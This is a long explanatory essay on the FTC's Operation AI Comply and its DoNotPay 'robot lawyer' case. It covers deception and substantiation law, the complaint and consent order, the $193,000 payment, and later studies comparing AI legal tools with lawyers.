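# Lesley Fair, Operation AI Comply and the DoNotPay "robot lawyer" case

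## Lesley Fair, the FTC Business Blog and the September 2024 sweep

On September 25, 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection and competition law, announced five cases about artificial intelligence under the name Operation AI Comply. One was against DoNotPay, which sold an online subscription as "the world's first robot lawyer". Three were against sellers of online shops that supposedly ran on AI, and one was against the maker of a writing tool that could produce customer reviews. The FTC brought all five under existing law, mainly Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce, whatever the industry.

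On the FTC's Business Blog, staff describe in plain language what a firm allegedly did and what other firms should learn from it. Companies can learn from the posts what the agency expects, though the posts are not law. Lesley Fair, a senior attorney, ran the blog for years, and in a 2023 post she treated an earlier AI case like any other advertising case. Much of that approach carried over to the September 2024 sweep.

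### Section 5 and the rule on evidence

Section 5 does not define deception, so the working test comes from the Policy Statement on Deception (FTC, 1983), a letter to the chairman of a House committee. A claim, omission or sales practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they choose or do.

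Because the test asks only what is likely to mislead, the agency does not have to show that an ad misled anyone. It looks at the whole advertisement, and a truthful line in the body may not correct a false headline, since reasonable people may read only the headline. The reasonableness requirement protects sellers from silly misreadings, such as the Commission's old example of a buyer who thinks all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But if an ad has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. Materiality is usually easy to establish because the Commission presumes it for any express claim, and often for claims about what a product is for, how well it works or what it costs.

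Sellers may use some puffery, meaning obvious exaggeration that ordinary people do not take seriously, but the allowance is limited. In a 1978 case, the seller of a television antenna argued that "electronic miracle" was mere puffery. The Commission disagreed because the phrase appeared among other grossly exaggerated claims and would make buyers more likely to believe the suggestion that the antenna was better than its rivals. A slogan like "robot lawyer" raises the same problem if the surrounding ad copy promises specific legal results.

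A separate rule, called substantiation, matters more for AI products than the deception test. It requires an advertiser to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. The FTC (1984) derived this duty from the deception test. An objective claim about a product implies that the seller has grounds for it, and buyers would rely on the claim less if they knew the seller had none. A seller without grounds has therefore misled them on a material point, even if the claim later turns out to be true.

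How much evidence is enough depends on the claim. If an ad promises a particular kind of proof ("tests prove"), the seller must have that proof. Otherwise the Commission weighs:

- the type of claim and the product
- the consequences if the claim is false, and the benefits if it is true
- the cost of developing the evidence
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field think reasonable

Evidence that a company gathers after an ad runs does not undo the violation, though it may persuade the Commission not to sue or to write a narrower order. This saves the FTC a good deal of work, because it can base a substantiation charge on what the company knew about its chatbot on the day the ad ran, without proving that the chatbot fails.

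### Fair and the Automators case

Fair spent 37 years in the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, according to *Who Is Lesley Fair?*, an episode of the podcast Our Curious Amalgam marking her retirement. The biography in Notre Dame Law School's *Presentation by Lesley Fair, Senior Attorney, Bureau of Consumer Protection* (2016) lists her earlier jobs as clerk to a federal district judge and staff counsel to the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit. When Tushnet interviewed her for *Lesley Fair of the FTC* (2010), she had already led numerous investigations of deceptive advertising and moved on to teaching companies how to comply. She also taught law students at Catholic University from 1984 and at George Washington University from 2009.

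*Federal Trade Commission Advertising Enforcement* (Fair, 2019), an outline of advertising law prepared for lawyers, gives a good idea of how Fair worked. It carries a notice that it does not reflect the opinions of the Bureau or the FTC. Fair covered deception in a few lines, adding that the agency need not prove actual injury. She was equally brief on unfairness, the other half of Section 5. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Pages of cases follow. Skechers agreed to $40 million in redress over claims that its shoes would help people lose weight and strengthen muscles. Other entries concern antifreeze, egg labels, a "brain training" program and a skin cream that supposedly made its users smaller. The legal test barely changes across these very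 different products.

In August 2023 Fair wrote about Automators, a company that had used AI in its sales pitch. Automators, which had earlier traded as Empire Ecommerce and Onyx Distribution, offered to set up and run online stores on Amazon and Walmart for investors, who would collect the profits. The FTC filed its *Complaint* (2023) in a federal court in California on August 8. The agency made the case public on August 22, after the court issued a temporary restraining order, according to Orrick's *FTC temporarily halts unlawful business opportunity scheme* (2023).

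Fair's post is no longer on the FTC Business Blog. In March 2025 the FTC removed more than 300 posts, leaving the blog with nothing dated between December 21, 2020 and March 7, 2025, according to Engadget's *The FTC has removed all business blog posts from the Biden administration*. The trade site New Cloth Market still has what appears to be the full text, under the title *Beware of Fraudulent Money Making AI Tools*, with a credit to the FTC but no byline. The text includes the joke that "AI" stands for "allegedly inaccurate". The attribution to Fair is based on Advertising Law Updates' *When the FTC Says "AI" Stands for "Allegedly Inaccurate"*, a post about the lawsuit in which a law firm thanked her by name for the joke.

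Most of the post retells the allegations. Investors paid between $10,000 and $125,000 up front. The company advertised results such as "597k in 8 months", and its representatives claimed monthly profit margins of 8% to 20%, which they attributed in part to "AI machine learning". It later sold coaching that would supposedly show people how to use ChatGPT to build an Amazon store earning $10,000 a month. According to the complaint, fewer than 10% of the stores it managed were active and making sales by June 2022, and by that October Amazon had suspended or terminated most of them for breaking its policies. The company typically offered customers who complained another store instead of a refund, on condition that they sign an agreement threatening legal action if they disparaged the company.

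Fair then drew advice for companies from each law that this conduct allegedly broke. The Business Opportunity Rule, an FTC regulation, requires sellers of money-making ventures to give prospective buyers a disclosure document and sets conditions on earnings claims. Fair advised companies to find out whether the rule covers them, and then to check their videos and social media posts as well as their formal ads. Section 5 requires companies to have proof before they make any objective claim, which Fair called "FTC 101", so she told them not to cite cherry-picked results or best-case scenarios. Because the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 protects customers' honest opinions, she also told companies to delete contract clauses that silence customers.

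None of this advice mentions AI. Fair treated the technology as fashionable wording for an earnings claim ("terminology du jour", in the post), and Automators would have needed the same proof whatever it credited for the profits. The FTC could count the stores that made sales without examining any software. The owners later settled and agreed to surrender millions in assets. The FTC also obtained a lifetime ban on the businesses and two of the owners selling business opportunities or coaching programs that involve online stores.

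Fair did not write the post on Operation AI Comply, which Julia Solomon Ensor signed on September 25, 2024. On September 16, Samuel Levine, director of the Bureau of Consumer Protection, had announced in his speech *A Record of Results for American Consumers* (2024) that Fair would leave the FTC that year after nearly four decades. He praised her stewardship of the blog and declared the date "Lesley Fair Day". Fair has given interviews since, including the retirement podcast and BakerHostetler's *You Have Lesley Fair Notice Pt. 1* (2025), but the published descriptions of these two episodes mention neither DoNotPay nor the sweep.

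### Ensor's post on the sweep

*Operation AI Comply* (Ensor, 2024) keeps the blog's light tone, opening with R2-D2 and the Jetsons' robot maid before turning to the five cases. The table combines Ensor's account with the FTC's press release from the same day. Everything in the middle column is an allegation.

| Company | Alleged conduct | Status on September 25, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | Sold a chatbot service as a substitute for a human lawyer, which it could not match | Proposed settlement, including a $193,000 payment; 30 days of public comment to follow |
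| Ascend Ecom | Promised large passive incomes from AI-powered online stores; refused guaranteed refunds; pressured customers over bad reviews; cost consumers at least $25 million | Lawsuit under way in California; court had temporarily halted the business and appointed a receiver |
| Ecommerce Empire Builders | Sold training for almost $2,000, and stores for up to $35,000, with "AI-powered" earnings claims it could not support | Lawsuit under way in Pennsylvania; temporary halt and receiver |
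| FBA Machine | Promised guaranteed income from stores using AI-powered software; threatened customers who tried to post honest reviews; cost consumers more than $15.9 million | Lawsuit under way in New Jersey since June 2024; temporary halt and receiver |
| Rytr | Sold a writing assistant that turned minimal input into detailed reviews, almost certainly false for the people who posted them | Proposed settlement; 30 days of public comment to follow |

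The three store cases closely resemble the earlier Automators case, and Ensor called them "oldies but not-so-goodies". They ended in orders that the FTC filed in May and June 2025. DLA Piper (2026) reads those orders as barring false claims that a product uses AI and misleading claims about what AI will do for the product's profitability, effectiveness or efficiency. Rytr differed because the FTC's main objection was to what customers could do with the tool, and it charged the company with unfairness as well as with supplying the means to deceive. The commissioners split 3-2 on Rytr, while all five voted for each of the other cases.

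Ensor then advised businesses shopping for AI tools to be skeptical of any product that claims to replace a qualified professional fully. She wrote that small mistakes in legal or financial matters lead to big problems, and that not every seller's tool can handle complicated, fact-heavy cases, though such tools can be a good starting point. She also warned them against using AI to write fake reviews of their own business, which may violate both the FTC Act and a recent FTC rule on reviews and testimonials.

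Her starting point for advertisers was that a company should not say it uses AI if it does not. Such false claims, along with unsupported claims about what a product's AI can do, are called AI washing. Ensor told readers that the FTC's technologists can examine a product and determine how it works. She also said that using an AI tool to develop a product does not mean the product itself contains AI.

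The rest of her advice to advertisers is close to Fair's. A company needs a reasonable basis for any claim, including one made in technical jargon. It must also follow any special rules that cover its product, such as those for business opportunities. Fair had warned against cherry-picked results, and Ensor likewise asked for "concrete data" showing that the promised earnings are typical of the company's customers. Ensor's list omits Fair's advice about contract clauses, although all three store cases involved alleged violations of the Consumer Review Fairness Act.

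So the core legal points are the same in both posts. Ensor's post adds a warning to buyers and treats "we use AI" as a factual claim that the FTC can check for itself. She also described wider work by the agency, which was looking at whether companies use AI for fraud or manipulation and whether automated tools have biased or discriminatory effects. She pointed to earlier cases, such as the one against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over its use of facial recognition. Some of this was new only in comparison with Fair's post. Ensor linked to six earlier pieces in a series called "AI and Your Business", the oldest of which, "Keep your AI claims in check", dates from February 2023.

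The evidence rule also still applies, although both posts have been removed. In 2025 the FTC settled with accessiBe, which had advertised a plug-in as a fully automated way to make any website compliant. The blog post on that case, signed only "BCP Staff", describes having proof before making claims as "advertising law 101", which changes one word of Fair's 2023 phrase and adds another.

DoNotPay fits this pattern less neatly than the store cases do. An earnings claim can be checked against what customers earned, but there is no equally obvious way to test a claim that software can do a lawyer's work. Ensor gives little guidance on this. Her warning about tools that claim to replace professionals is addressed to potential buyers. Sellers got the general rule that they need a reasonable basis for their claims, but no indication of what sort of testing would provide one.

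## What DoNotPay claimed and what it had not tested

DoNotPay began with parking tickets. Joshua Browder founded it in 2015, while a student at Stanford, around a chatbot that helped drivers contest their fines, according to the legal news site Above the Law. It grew into a subscription service for American consumers, with a General Membership at $36 every two months and, from 2021, a Small Business Protection Plan at $49.99 a month. (Both prices moved around over the years.)

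Many of the features had little to do with law. Members could make passport photos, find rebates or arrange to donate plasma for cash. The FTC's case is about the legal features, which included demand letters, divorce settlements, restraining orders, living trusts and lawsuits in small claims court. Most of the detail on how these worked comes from the agency's complaint, *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*, formally issued on January 14, 2025, and from a paralegal who had tried the service two years earlier. DoNotPay neither admitted nor denied the complaint's allegations.

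### The advertising

DoNotPay used the "world's first robot lawyer" slogan on its website, in the Apple and Google app stores and on TikTok, and told people they could sue anyone "at the press of a button". Its site also carried interviews in which Browder talked about replacing the $200 billion legal industry with artificial intelligence. DoNotPay prominently quoted the Los Angeles Times as calling the robot lawyer's work "astonishingly similar – if not more – to what human lawyers do", but the words came from a high-school student's opinion piece on High School Insider, a part of the newspaper's site where young people post their own writing.

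The pages for individual features were more specific. DoNotPay warned people with a broken contract against "iffy" letter templates and offered them an "ironclad" demand letter tailored to their case, plus a script to read out if the dispute reached small claims court. It offered defamation victims a cease-and-desist letter with "the most relevant state legislation". On a page about contracts, the company said that drafting one takes legal knowledge, so the obvious choice would be to hire a lawyer, but that lawyers can be pricey. It then offered its chatbot, which comes close to claiming outright that the software could stand in for the lawyer.

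### The assault letter

The complaint describes one legal feature from start to finish. An assault victim who chose "Sue Now" had to give the chatbot only a short phrase describing the incident. The chat ended by inviting the user to enter any other questions or concerns, which looks like the place to mention a broken arm, or that the assault happened three years ago. Whatever the user typed there, the chatbot replied with thanks and a note that it would not ask for personal details again once the user had set them. The service then generated a half-page demand letter consisting of the user's phrase, a sum of money and a warning that failure to settle could lead to a costly judgment.

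A lawyer would have needed to know when the assault happened, because the right to sue expires. The lawyer would also have asked where it happened and where the attacker lives, which affect what court can hear the case. Small claims courts cap the amount a person can claim, so the lawyer would have asked what the injuries cost too. The FTC listed time limits, jurisdiction and compensation limits among the complications that DoNotPay claimed its legal expertise would avoid. Most lawyers would also ask about witnesses, medical records and whether the other side will plead self-defense. Without any of this information, nobody can tell whether the sum in the letter is sensible or whether it is already too late to sue.

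The FTC chose this example and gave no figures on how often the service produced something equally thin. It did report subscribers' complaints that the service had not asked for information relevant to their contract claims, had missed important legal issues and had generated documents unfit for use. So the assault letter is good evidence that the service could generate a document from very little information, but weaker evidence about the average document.

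### Two counts and two kinds of proof

Count I concerns the claim that DoNotPay's technology operates like a human lawyer. The FTC read the ads to mean that the technology applied the relevant law to each subscriber's situation, used legal expertise to avoid complications, and found legal violations on business websites. The agency alleged that these claims were false or misleading, or that DoNotPay could not substantiate them when it made them. Because lack of substantiation was enough, the FTC could win without proving that the documents were bad.

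In Count II, the FTC alleged that two narrower claims were simply false. DoNotPay had advertised a tool that would check a small business's website for hundreds of violations of federal and state law, using only the owner's email address, and so help the business avoid as much as $125,000 in legal fees. According to the FTC, the tool did not do this. The company had also advertised that a General Membership could protect a copyright and produce defamation letters, non-compete agreements and residential leases, at times when members could not use those features. This second allegation is about whether the features were available, regardless of how good the AI was.

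In its 1984 policy statement, the FTC explained that the timing of evidence matters only when a company is charged with lacking substantiation. DoNotPay could therefore have answered Count II, which alleged falsity, by showing in 2024 that the website check had worked all along, but a favorable test of its demand letters that year would have come too late for Count I, which alleged lack of substantiation.

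### The argument from missing evidence

The substantiation charge in Count I has four steps:

1. DoNotPay's advertising led reasonable people to expect work like a lawyer's.
2. That is an objective claim, so DoNotPay needed evidence for it before the ads ran.
3. DoNotPay had not tested whether its legal features operated like a human lawyer. Its employees had not checked the quality and accuracy of what most of those features produced, and it had engaged no attorneys to do so.
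4. DoNotPay therefore broke the law by running the ads, even if some of its documents were good.

The FTC expects companies to notice the reasonable interpretations of their ads and to have evidence for those too. DoNotPay therefore probably could not have defeated the first step by pointing out that it never expressly said its software works like a lawyer. The Los Angeles Times line it borrowed also comes very close to saying so.

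The third step is narrower than some coverage suggested. Gizmodo's *DoNotPay Has to Pay Up Over ‘World’s First Robot Lawyer’* reported that the company never hired a lawyer to work on the product, whereas the FTC alleged only that it had no lawyers testing its quality. The word "most" also leaves open the possibility that employees tested a few features. But a few checks by non-lawyers would be weak support for DoNotPay's claim to fight companies and the government across two hundred areas of law.

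The FTC added that none of the underlying technology, which included a connection to OpenAI's ChatGPT, had been trained on a comprehensive and current body of American law. This seems to me the least important of its points, because a general model may write a decent letter without special training, and someone has to read the letters to find out whether it did.

The last step can make a true claim unlawful, which strikes many people as odd. It goes back to the FTC's 1972 decision about Un-Burn, a sunburn product that Pfizer had advertised with the claim that it "anesthetizes nerves". Armstrong explains the economic reasoning in *Pivotal Moments for Ad Law in the 70s*, writing that a manufacturer can confirm a claim at far less cost to society than its customers can, and that customers should not have to enter an "economic gamble" to find out. Cas Hobbs, who helped draft the opinion as an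 adviser to the FTC's chairman, recalled that it shifted the burden of proof in false advertising cases.

*The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a 1973 note in the Duke Law Journal, criticized the test, arguing that Congress had expected an ad's legality to depend on whether it was true. It also objected that an advertiser could weigh all the factors in the Pfizer opinion and the FTC could then weigh the same factors and reach the opposite result. I think the second objection is a serious one for a company with some evidence and no way of knowing whether it is enough, but DoNotPay allegedly had almost no evidence.

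### Applying the Pfizer factors

Under several of the Pfizer factors, which the FTC restated in 1984, DoNotPay needed a good deal of evidence because its claims were specific and its customers were badly placed to judge the product. In its 1983 statement on deception, the FTC said it would look closely before suing over cheap, frequently purchased products that people can easily evaluate, because their sellers depend on repeat customers. DoNotPay was cheap, but someone who has never hired a lawyer may not recognize a bad demand letter until the other side ignores it.

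Under the Pfizer opinion, a company needs more evidence for a claim that could injure someone if false than for one that could only cost them a little money. The harm from a bad legal document falls somewhere between. The subscription fee is a small loss, but a customer who relies on a defective letter could lose their legal claim. DoNotPay also offered prenuptial and custody agreements, where mistakes can be worse.

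The benefits of a truthful claim, however, favor requiring less testing. A cheap service that could do a lawyer's work would be very valuable to people who now go without one, and a very expensive testing requirement might keep it off the market. In a joint statement quoted by Above the Law, FTC chair Lina Khan and Commissioner Melissa Holyoak said they hoped AI would make many services cheaper. But basic testing need not have been expensive. DoNotPay could have paid a few lawyers to grade a sample of documents from each feature, and the company had raised more than $25 million from investors, according to Techdirt, a technology news site.

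The remaining factor is the amount of evidence that experts consider reasonable. It is the hardest to apply because the FTC pointed to no accepted test for legal software. But the Pfizer opinion did not require formal tests for every claim. For some, the informed judgment of experts could be enough, and DoNotPay had not engaged a lawyer to provide it.

### Was "robot lawyer" just puffery?

DoNotPay settled, so it never had to argue its case before a judge. If it had, it might well have said that "the world's first robot lawyer" was a joke or a boast, and that the law allows boasts.

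*Rebecca Tushnet, Harvard Law School, On Puffery* (2019) reports that one appeals court recognized two forms of puffery: blustering exaggeration that no reasonable buyer would rely on, and claims of superiority so vague that they amount to opinion. Tushnet, a law professor, objected that courts assume without evidence that consumers ignore such talk. If she is right, the puffery defense already gives advertisers too much room.

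In the 1963 FTC case that supplied the Danish pastry example, the seller of an inflatable swimming aid claimed that it was "invisible" under a bathing suit and made the wearer "unsinkable". The Commission let "invisible" pass as too far-fetched to worry about, but found "unsinkable" deceptive. Similarly, nobody expected a "robot lawyer" to be a physical robot, but people could reasonably expect it to do legal work.

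Browder's remarks make it harder to treat the slogan as a joke. In Law Society Gazette Ireland's *Robot lawyer to argue in court in world first* (2023), he said of lawyers, "Technology can do their job." In an interview quoted by Above the Law (2023), he said that the average person should not have to see a lawyer unless they face something like a burglary charge. These remarks matter legally because the FTC presumes that an interpretation is reasonable if the advertiser intended it.

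The FTC also judges an ad from the viewpoint of the group it targets. Above the Law's *Robot Lawyer CEO Discovers Too Late* (2023) reports that when a podcast host suggested Browder's offer to have AI argue a case in court would break the law, Browder replied that "it's not a crime to do good marketing". Lawyers had ridiculed the idea, but Browder said the real audience was people outside the big cities, "in places like Kentucky who get ripped off by Comcast". Someone in a dispute with a cable company who can't afford legal fees has more reason than a lawyer to take "robot lawyer" literally.

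On its own, the slogan "robot lawyer" might have passed as lawful puffery. So might "ironclad", since a court in 1946 accepted words like "perfect" and "amazing" as puffing. But an offer to write a letter using the defamation law of the customer's state is a factual claim, and a buyer who reads it next to "robot lawyer" will take the slogan more seriously. A puffery defense would not have helped DoNotPay on Count II.

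### Earlier warnings

The State Bar of California, which regulates the state's lawyers, began investigating whether DoNotPay was practicing law without a license in November 2021, well before the FTC's complaint. According to the FTC, Browder promised the Bar in January 2022 that the company would stop calling the service the world's first robot lawyer, but it continued to do so.

Kathryn Tewson, an investigative paralegal at a New York law firm, looked into DoNotPay as a side project, according to ABA Journal's *Inside the claims against DoNotPay's Joshua Browder*. In January 2023 she paid DoNotPay $36 and requested three documents, then described the results in Techdirt's *The World’s First Robot Lawyer Isn’t A Lawyer*. DoNotPay estimated that a defamation letter would take one hour and a divorce settlement eight hours, but she had received neither two days later.

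For her third request, Tewson started from a page about suing for assault, but the menu did not offer assault, so she chose breach of contract. She wanted to sue in small claims court but got another demand letter, this time instantly. She had put her imaginary opponent in Canada and claimed about $17,000. The service did not flag the jurisdiction, the age of the claim or whether a small claims court could hear a claim that large. The letter also offered a payment plan that she had never mentioned.

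Tewson suspected that people were finishing the slower documents by hand. Browder denied it, told her the system had flagged her account because her activity did not look authentic, and refunded her. The flag is believable, since she had invented her cases, but it does not explain the faults in the letter that did arrive. Browder later said on a podcast that DoNotPay had delivered her first document and then flagged her, but Techdirt pointed out that she had requested the two delayed documents first.

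In a follow-up on *Kathryn Tewson's Techdirt Profile* (2023), Tewson wrote that Browder had banned her account and changed the terms of service to forbid test use. If so, DoNotPay was stopping customers from testing its legal documents, most of which it had not tested itself. She then asked a New York court to order DoNotPay to preserve and hand over evidence for a planned consumer lawsuit, calling the matter "a $36 dollar fraud".

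Her test covers one customer and one finished letter, but the three gaps she found are the three complications the FTC later listed. Techdirt inferred that her work had inspired the agency's case, which is plausible, though the complaint does not mention her.

Under pressure from Tewson, Browder announced in January 2023 that DoNotPay would drop services such as divorce settlements and stick to consumer rights. Yet the FTC captured pages advertising defamation letters in March and May. The company may have withdrawn the products but left the ads up, which could explain the unavailable features in Count II. In June the State Bar sent a cease-and-desist notice, and DoNotPay affirmed the same day that it had removed the slogan, the "sue anyone" claims and every product that generated legal documents. The slogan was still in both app stores that November, and the FTC found it on a page about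 Denver parking tickets in April 2024.

The FTC did not need any of this to prove a violation, because advertisers are strictly liable under the FTC Act, as Fair noted in her 2019 outline. But after January 2022, DoNotPay could hardly claim it didn't know that some people took "robot lawyer" seriously.

### DoNotPay's answer

A DoNotPay spokeswoman told Gizmodo in a statement that the company was pleased to have settled without admitting liability. She said the complaint related to "a few hundred customers some years ago", out of millions of people, and to services the company had long since discontinued.

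If the number is right, the harm was limited, which is a fair argument for a modest payment but matters less to whether the ads were deceptive. Gizmodo also asked about the allegation that no lawyer had checked the AI's work, but the company did not address it.

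## What the settlement requires and what would count as proof

DoNotPay settled by accepting a consent order, which is as binding as an order imposed after litigation. The FTC's *DoNotPay, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) gave the public until October 30, 2024 to comment on the draft. The final terms are in the FTC's *Decision and Order*, dated January 14, 2025. The FTC says the commissioners voted 5-0 to approve it on January 16, and it announced the result on February 11. The two-day gap makes little practical difference, though the order's 20-year term runs from January 14.

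### What DoNotPay can still say

The settlement's main provision covers any express or implied claim that DoNotPay's service operates like a human lawyer, including the three versions of that claim in Count I. DoNotPay may still call its product a robot lawyer or make similar claims, but only if the claim is not misleading and the company already has, and relies on, "competent and reliable evidence" that it is true.

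This condition extends beyond law to any online DoNotPay product that supposedly provides a professional service, meaning work that people traditionally do and that requires either long specialized study or creative talent. The order's examples include accounting, architecture, translation, photography and veterinary services. The condition also covers performance claims about everything on DoNotPay's own website and app, including those about passport photos.

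A second provision bars DoNotPay from misrepresenting whether its software can check a website or document for legal violations, whether it will save customers legal fees, or what a subscription includes. A false claim on any of these subjects breaks the order even if DoNotPay had good reason to believe it.

The order binds the company, its successors, and any officers or others who act with the company and know of the order. Browder is not personally a party, so the order probably wouldn't cover a separate company of his. The FTC got more in the Automators case, where two of the owners accepted lifetime bans.

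Several other terms make a breach easier to catch:

- For ten years, DoNotPay must create records of its advertising and of complaints, and keep each for five years. It must also keep the evidence behind each claim, along with any test or complaint that casts doubt on it.
- It must report on its compliance, under penalty of perjury, after one year and then annually for three more.
- FTC staff may pose as customers without warning, whatever DoNotPay's terms of service say about test use.
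- The order lasts until January 2045, or longer if the FTC sues over a breach.

Within 180 days of the order's date, DoNotPay also had to email people who first subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The FTC described this email to commenters as a notice about "the limitations of the service's law-related features", but the required text says less than that. It tells customers that the FTC considers some of the advertising false or unsupported, that DoNotPay neither admits nor denies this, and that the company has changed its ads. It has no warning that might have prompted a customer who had already sent a demand letter to get the letter and the time limit checked.

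### The $193,000

Engadget's *DoNotPay 'robot lawyer' fined $193K by the FTC* is inexact in calling the payment a fine. *What Can You Buy for $51,744*, a blog post from the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, explains that the FTC normally can't get civil penalties just because an ad is deceptive. One exception requires the FTC to prove that the company knew its conduct was unlawful and that the agency had already issued a written decision against such conduct. The DoNotPay order instead provides for "monetary relief", which the FTC may spend on refunds or related relief. Any unused money goes to the US Treasury.

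It is unclear whether any customer got money back. The FTC told commenters that the payment was for "consumer redress", and the order requires DoNotPay to hand over the customer information needed for refunds. But as of January 2026, the FTC page on the case did not mention any refunds. The money may have gone to the Treasury. According to the FTC's 2024 report on refunds, that is what usually happens when there is too little for meaningful payments. One customer had sued DoNotPay separately, saying that some of his documents were too badly drafted to use. The company agreed to settle that case in June 2024, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

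At $36 every two months, a membership cost $216 a year, so the $193,000 settlement equals about 894 yearly memberships. If the complaint concerned only "a few hundred customers", as DoNotPay said, the money would repay a year's fees to all of them. It would give 10,000 subscribers $19.30 each, roughly half of one bill.

Techdirt called the sum "small potatoes" for a company that had raised more than $25 million, and it is less than 1% of that amount. The article also argued that the order matters more than the payment, because companies often get into serious trouble with the FTC by violating an order that at first seemed a minor penalty.

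A federal court can impose a civil penalty for each violation of a final FTC order, according to an agency memo on its powers (FTC, 2025). In July 2026, the maximum was $53,088 per violation, according to the online edition of federal regulations (eCFR, *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*, 2025). Four violations at the maximum would cost DoNotPay more than the settlement. But the FTC would have to notice the breach and go to court, and the court might set a much lower penalty.

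### Requests the FTC turned down

The FTC received five comments on the draft. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group, generally supported it but wanted an explanation of how the AI works and clear disclaimers that its legal advice might be wrong. In its own summary, EPIC (2024) also mentioned documentation of training data and validation. The Center for AI and Digital Policy asked for audits before release and throughout the product's life, with similar independent audits from the developer of the underlying AI system. Both groups wanted limits on the personal data that DoNotPay collects. An anonymous commenter wanted a criminal penalty, which the FTC cannot impose.

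The FTC (2025) refused every request in its replies. It considered the data limits unnecessary because the relief already fitted the allegations, which were about advertising. It said the evidence requirement sufficiently addressed DoNotPay's claims about its AI "without specifically mandating testing and auditing". It gave EPIC a similar answer about disclaimers, citing the ban on misleading and unsupported claims.

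These reasons make sense in a deception case, but the resulting settlement could leave faults in the product undetected. DoNotPay has to test its letters against a lawyer's work before advertising them as such, but not if it advertises only that its software drafts letters. For that claim, it needs evidence that the software drafts letters, and perhaps that they are fit to send, since an ad may imply as much. An audit could have found faults in features that the company never made claims about. On the other hand, the settlement needed DoNotPay's agreement, and a duty to audit the whole product would have been a lot to ask in a case about its ads.

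### Competent and reliable evidence

The order's definition of acceptable evidence has several parts, and DoNotPay must satisfy all of them before it makes a claim:

- The evidence must draw on the expertise of professionals in the relevant field. For a robot lawyer that means lawyers, so a customer survey would not be enough.
- Qualified people must produce and evaluate it objectively. They need not be independent, so DoNotPay could hire the lawyers itself.
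- The profession must generally accept that the method gives accurate and reliable results.
- There must be enough good evidence by the standards of the field, considering everything else that is known. One favorable test does not cancel out three unfavorable ones.
- It must show that the particular claim is true.

The settlement's evidence standard is stricter than the ordinary rule in one respect, because it leaves out two of the Pfizer factors, the cost of developing evidence and the benefits of a true claim. DoNotPay may therefore need more evidence than a competitor making the same claim.

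The general acceptance requirement is awkward because, read strictly, it would bar DoNotPay from advertising a robot lawyer until the profession had agreed on a standard test. It is more sensible to ask whether the company used methods that lawyers already trust, such as having experienced lawyers grade documents without knowing who wrote them. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, proposes that evaluations should establish whether a tool outperforms the status quo at a defined task and how its errors differ from typical human errors.

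### Recent tests of AI against lawyers

The case concerned a service that DoNotPay advertised mainly in 2023. The FTC did not measure how well AI in general could do legal work, and the complaint contains no measurements of current models. Researchers have since run many of the kinds of tests that DoNotPay allegedly skipped, and AI did very well on some of them.

In February 2025, Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, published a comparison of legal AI tools and lawyers based on more than 500 samples of legal work. The lawyers received what looked like ordinary client requests and did not know they were being benchmarked, according to LawNext's *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First-of-its-Kind Benchmark Study* (2025). One AI tool, Oliver, did better than the lawyers at summarizing documents and answering questions about them.

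In October 2025, Vals AI compared ChatGPT and three specialized products with practicing lawyers on 200 legal research questions. All four products outscored the lawyers and were within four points of one another (LawNext, *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*, 2025). Scott (2025), in *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds*, noted that the lawyers still did better on more nuanced issues.

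There are two reasons for caution about that second comparison. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), the lawyers worked without generative AI, which many lawyers now use, and at least one major vendor took part but did not want its results published. Vendors may withhold their scores in a voluntary study, but DoNotPay would have to keep a bad result on file and consider it before making a related claim.

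*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, a May 2026 working paper by Stone, Salinas and colleagues, comes closest to the method in the order. Sixteen US law professors wrote 40 questions that a contracts student might ask, answered them, and then judged human and AI answers without knowing which was which. They preferred the AI answer in about 75% of 2,918 comparisons. They flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful, compared with 12.1% of their colleagues' answers. The researchers matched the AI answers to the human ones in length and structure, according to Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, so the professors were not simply rewarding longer answers.

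This would be good support for an ad saying that a chatbot explains contract law as well as a professor does. It would be weaker support for the "robot lawyer" claim, because a student's question can be answered as asked, while a client may leave out the fact that decides the case.

AI looks less impressive in tests closer to that problem. Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, turned 65 court cases about unlicensed legal practice into scripted conversations with 23 chatbots. Four attorneys, who each reviewed ten conversations in their own field, found that the chatbots often failed to ask for essential facts. For example, some did not ask car accident victims about neurological injuries, though people often mention only their broken bones. Chatbots also suggested opening demands that were too low. These faults closely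 resemble those in DoNotPay's assault letter, even though some of the chatbots were far newer. But 40 conversations is a small sample, and no human lawyers handled the same cases for comparison.

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), another Vals AI project, scored answers more strictly. Fifteen practicing attorneys helped write and review 413 research questions, each with a list of points that a correct answer must include. An answer passed only if it covered every point and its citations checked out. The best of thirteen models, Claude Opus 4.8, passed on 42.9% of questions, but scored 85.4% with partial credit. No lawyers took the test, so the pass rate cannot be compared with theirs, and the models all date from the first half of 2026. Building the test took about four attorney-hours per question, or around 1,650 hours in total.

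Court results are closer to what customers care about, but they are harder to interpret. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, examined 12,842 federal complaints by people without lawyers and flagged recent ones whose style suggested AI drafting. The flagged complaints cited more law, yet 61.1% ended in dismissal, compared with 53.6% of similar unflagged ones. Cohen-Sasson could not observe who had used AI, and the study does not establish that AI caused the difference. People with weak claims may be more likely to sue once drafting is easy. The study also compares the flagged complaints with others filed without a lawyer, which is the right baseline for a product sold as better than nothing, but a product sold as a lawyer should be compared with lawyers.

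### Testing the standard on harder cases

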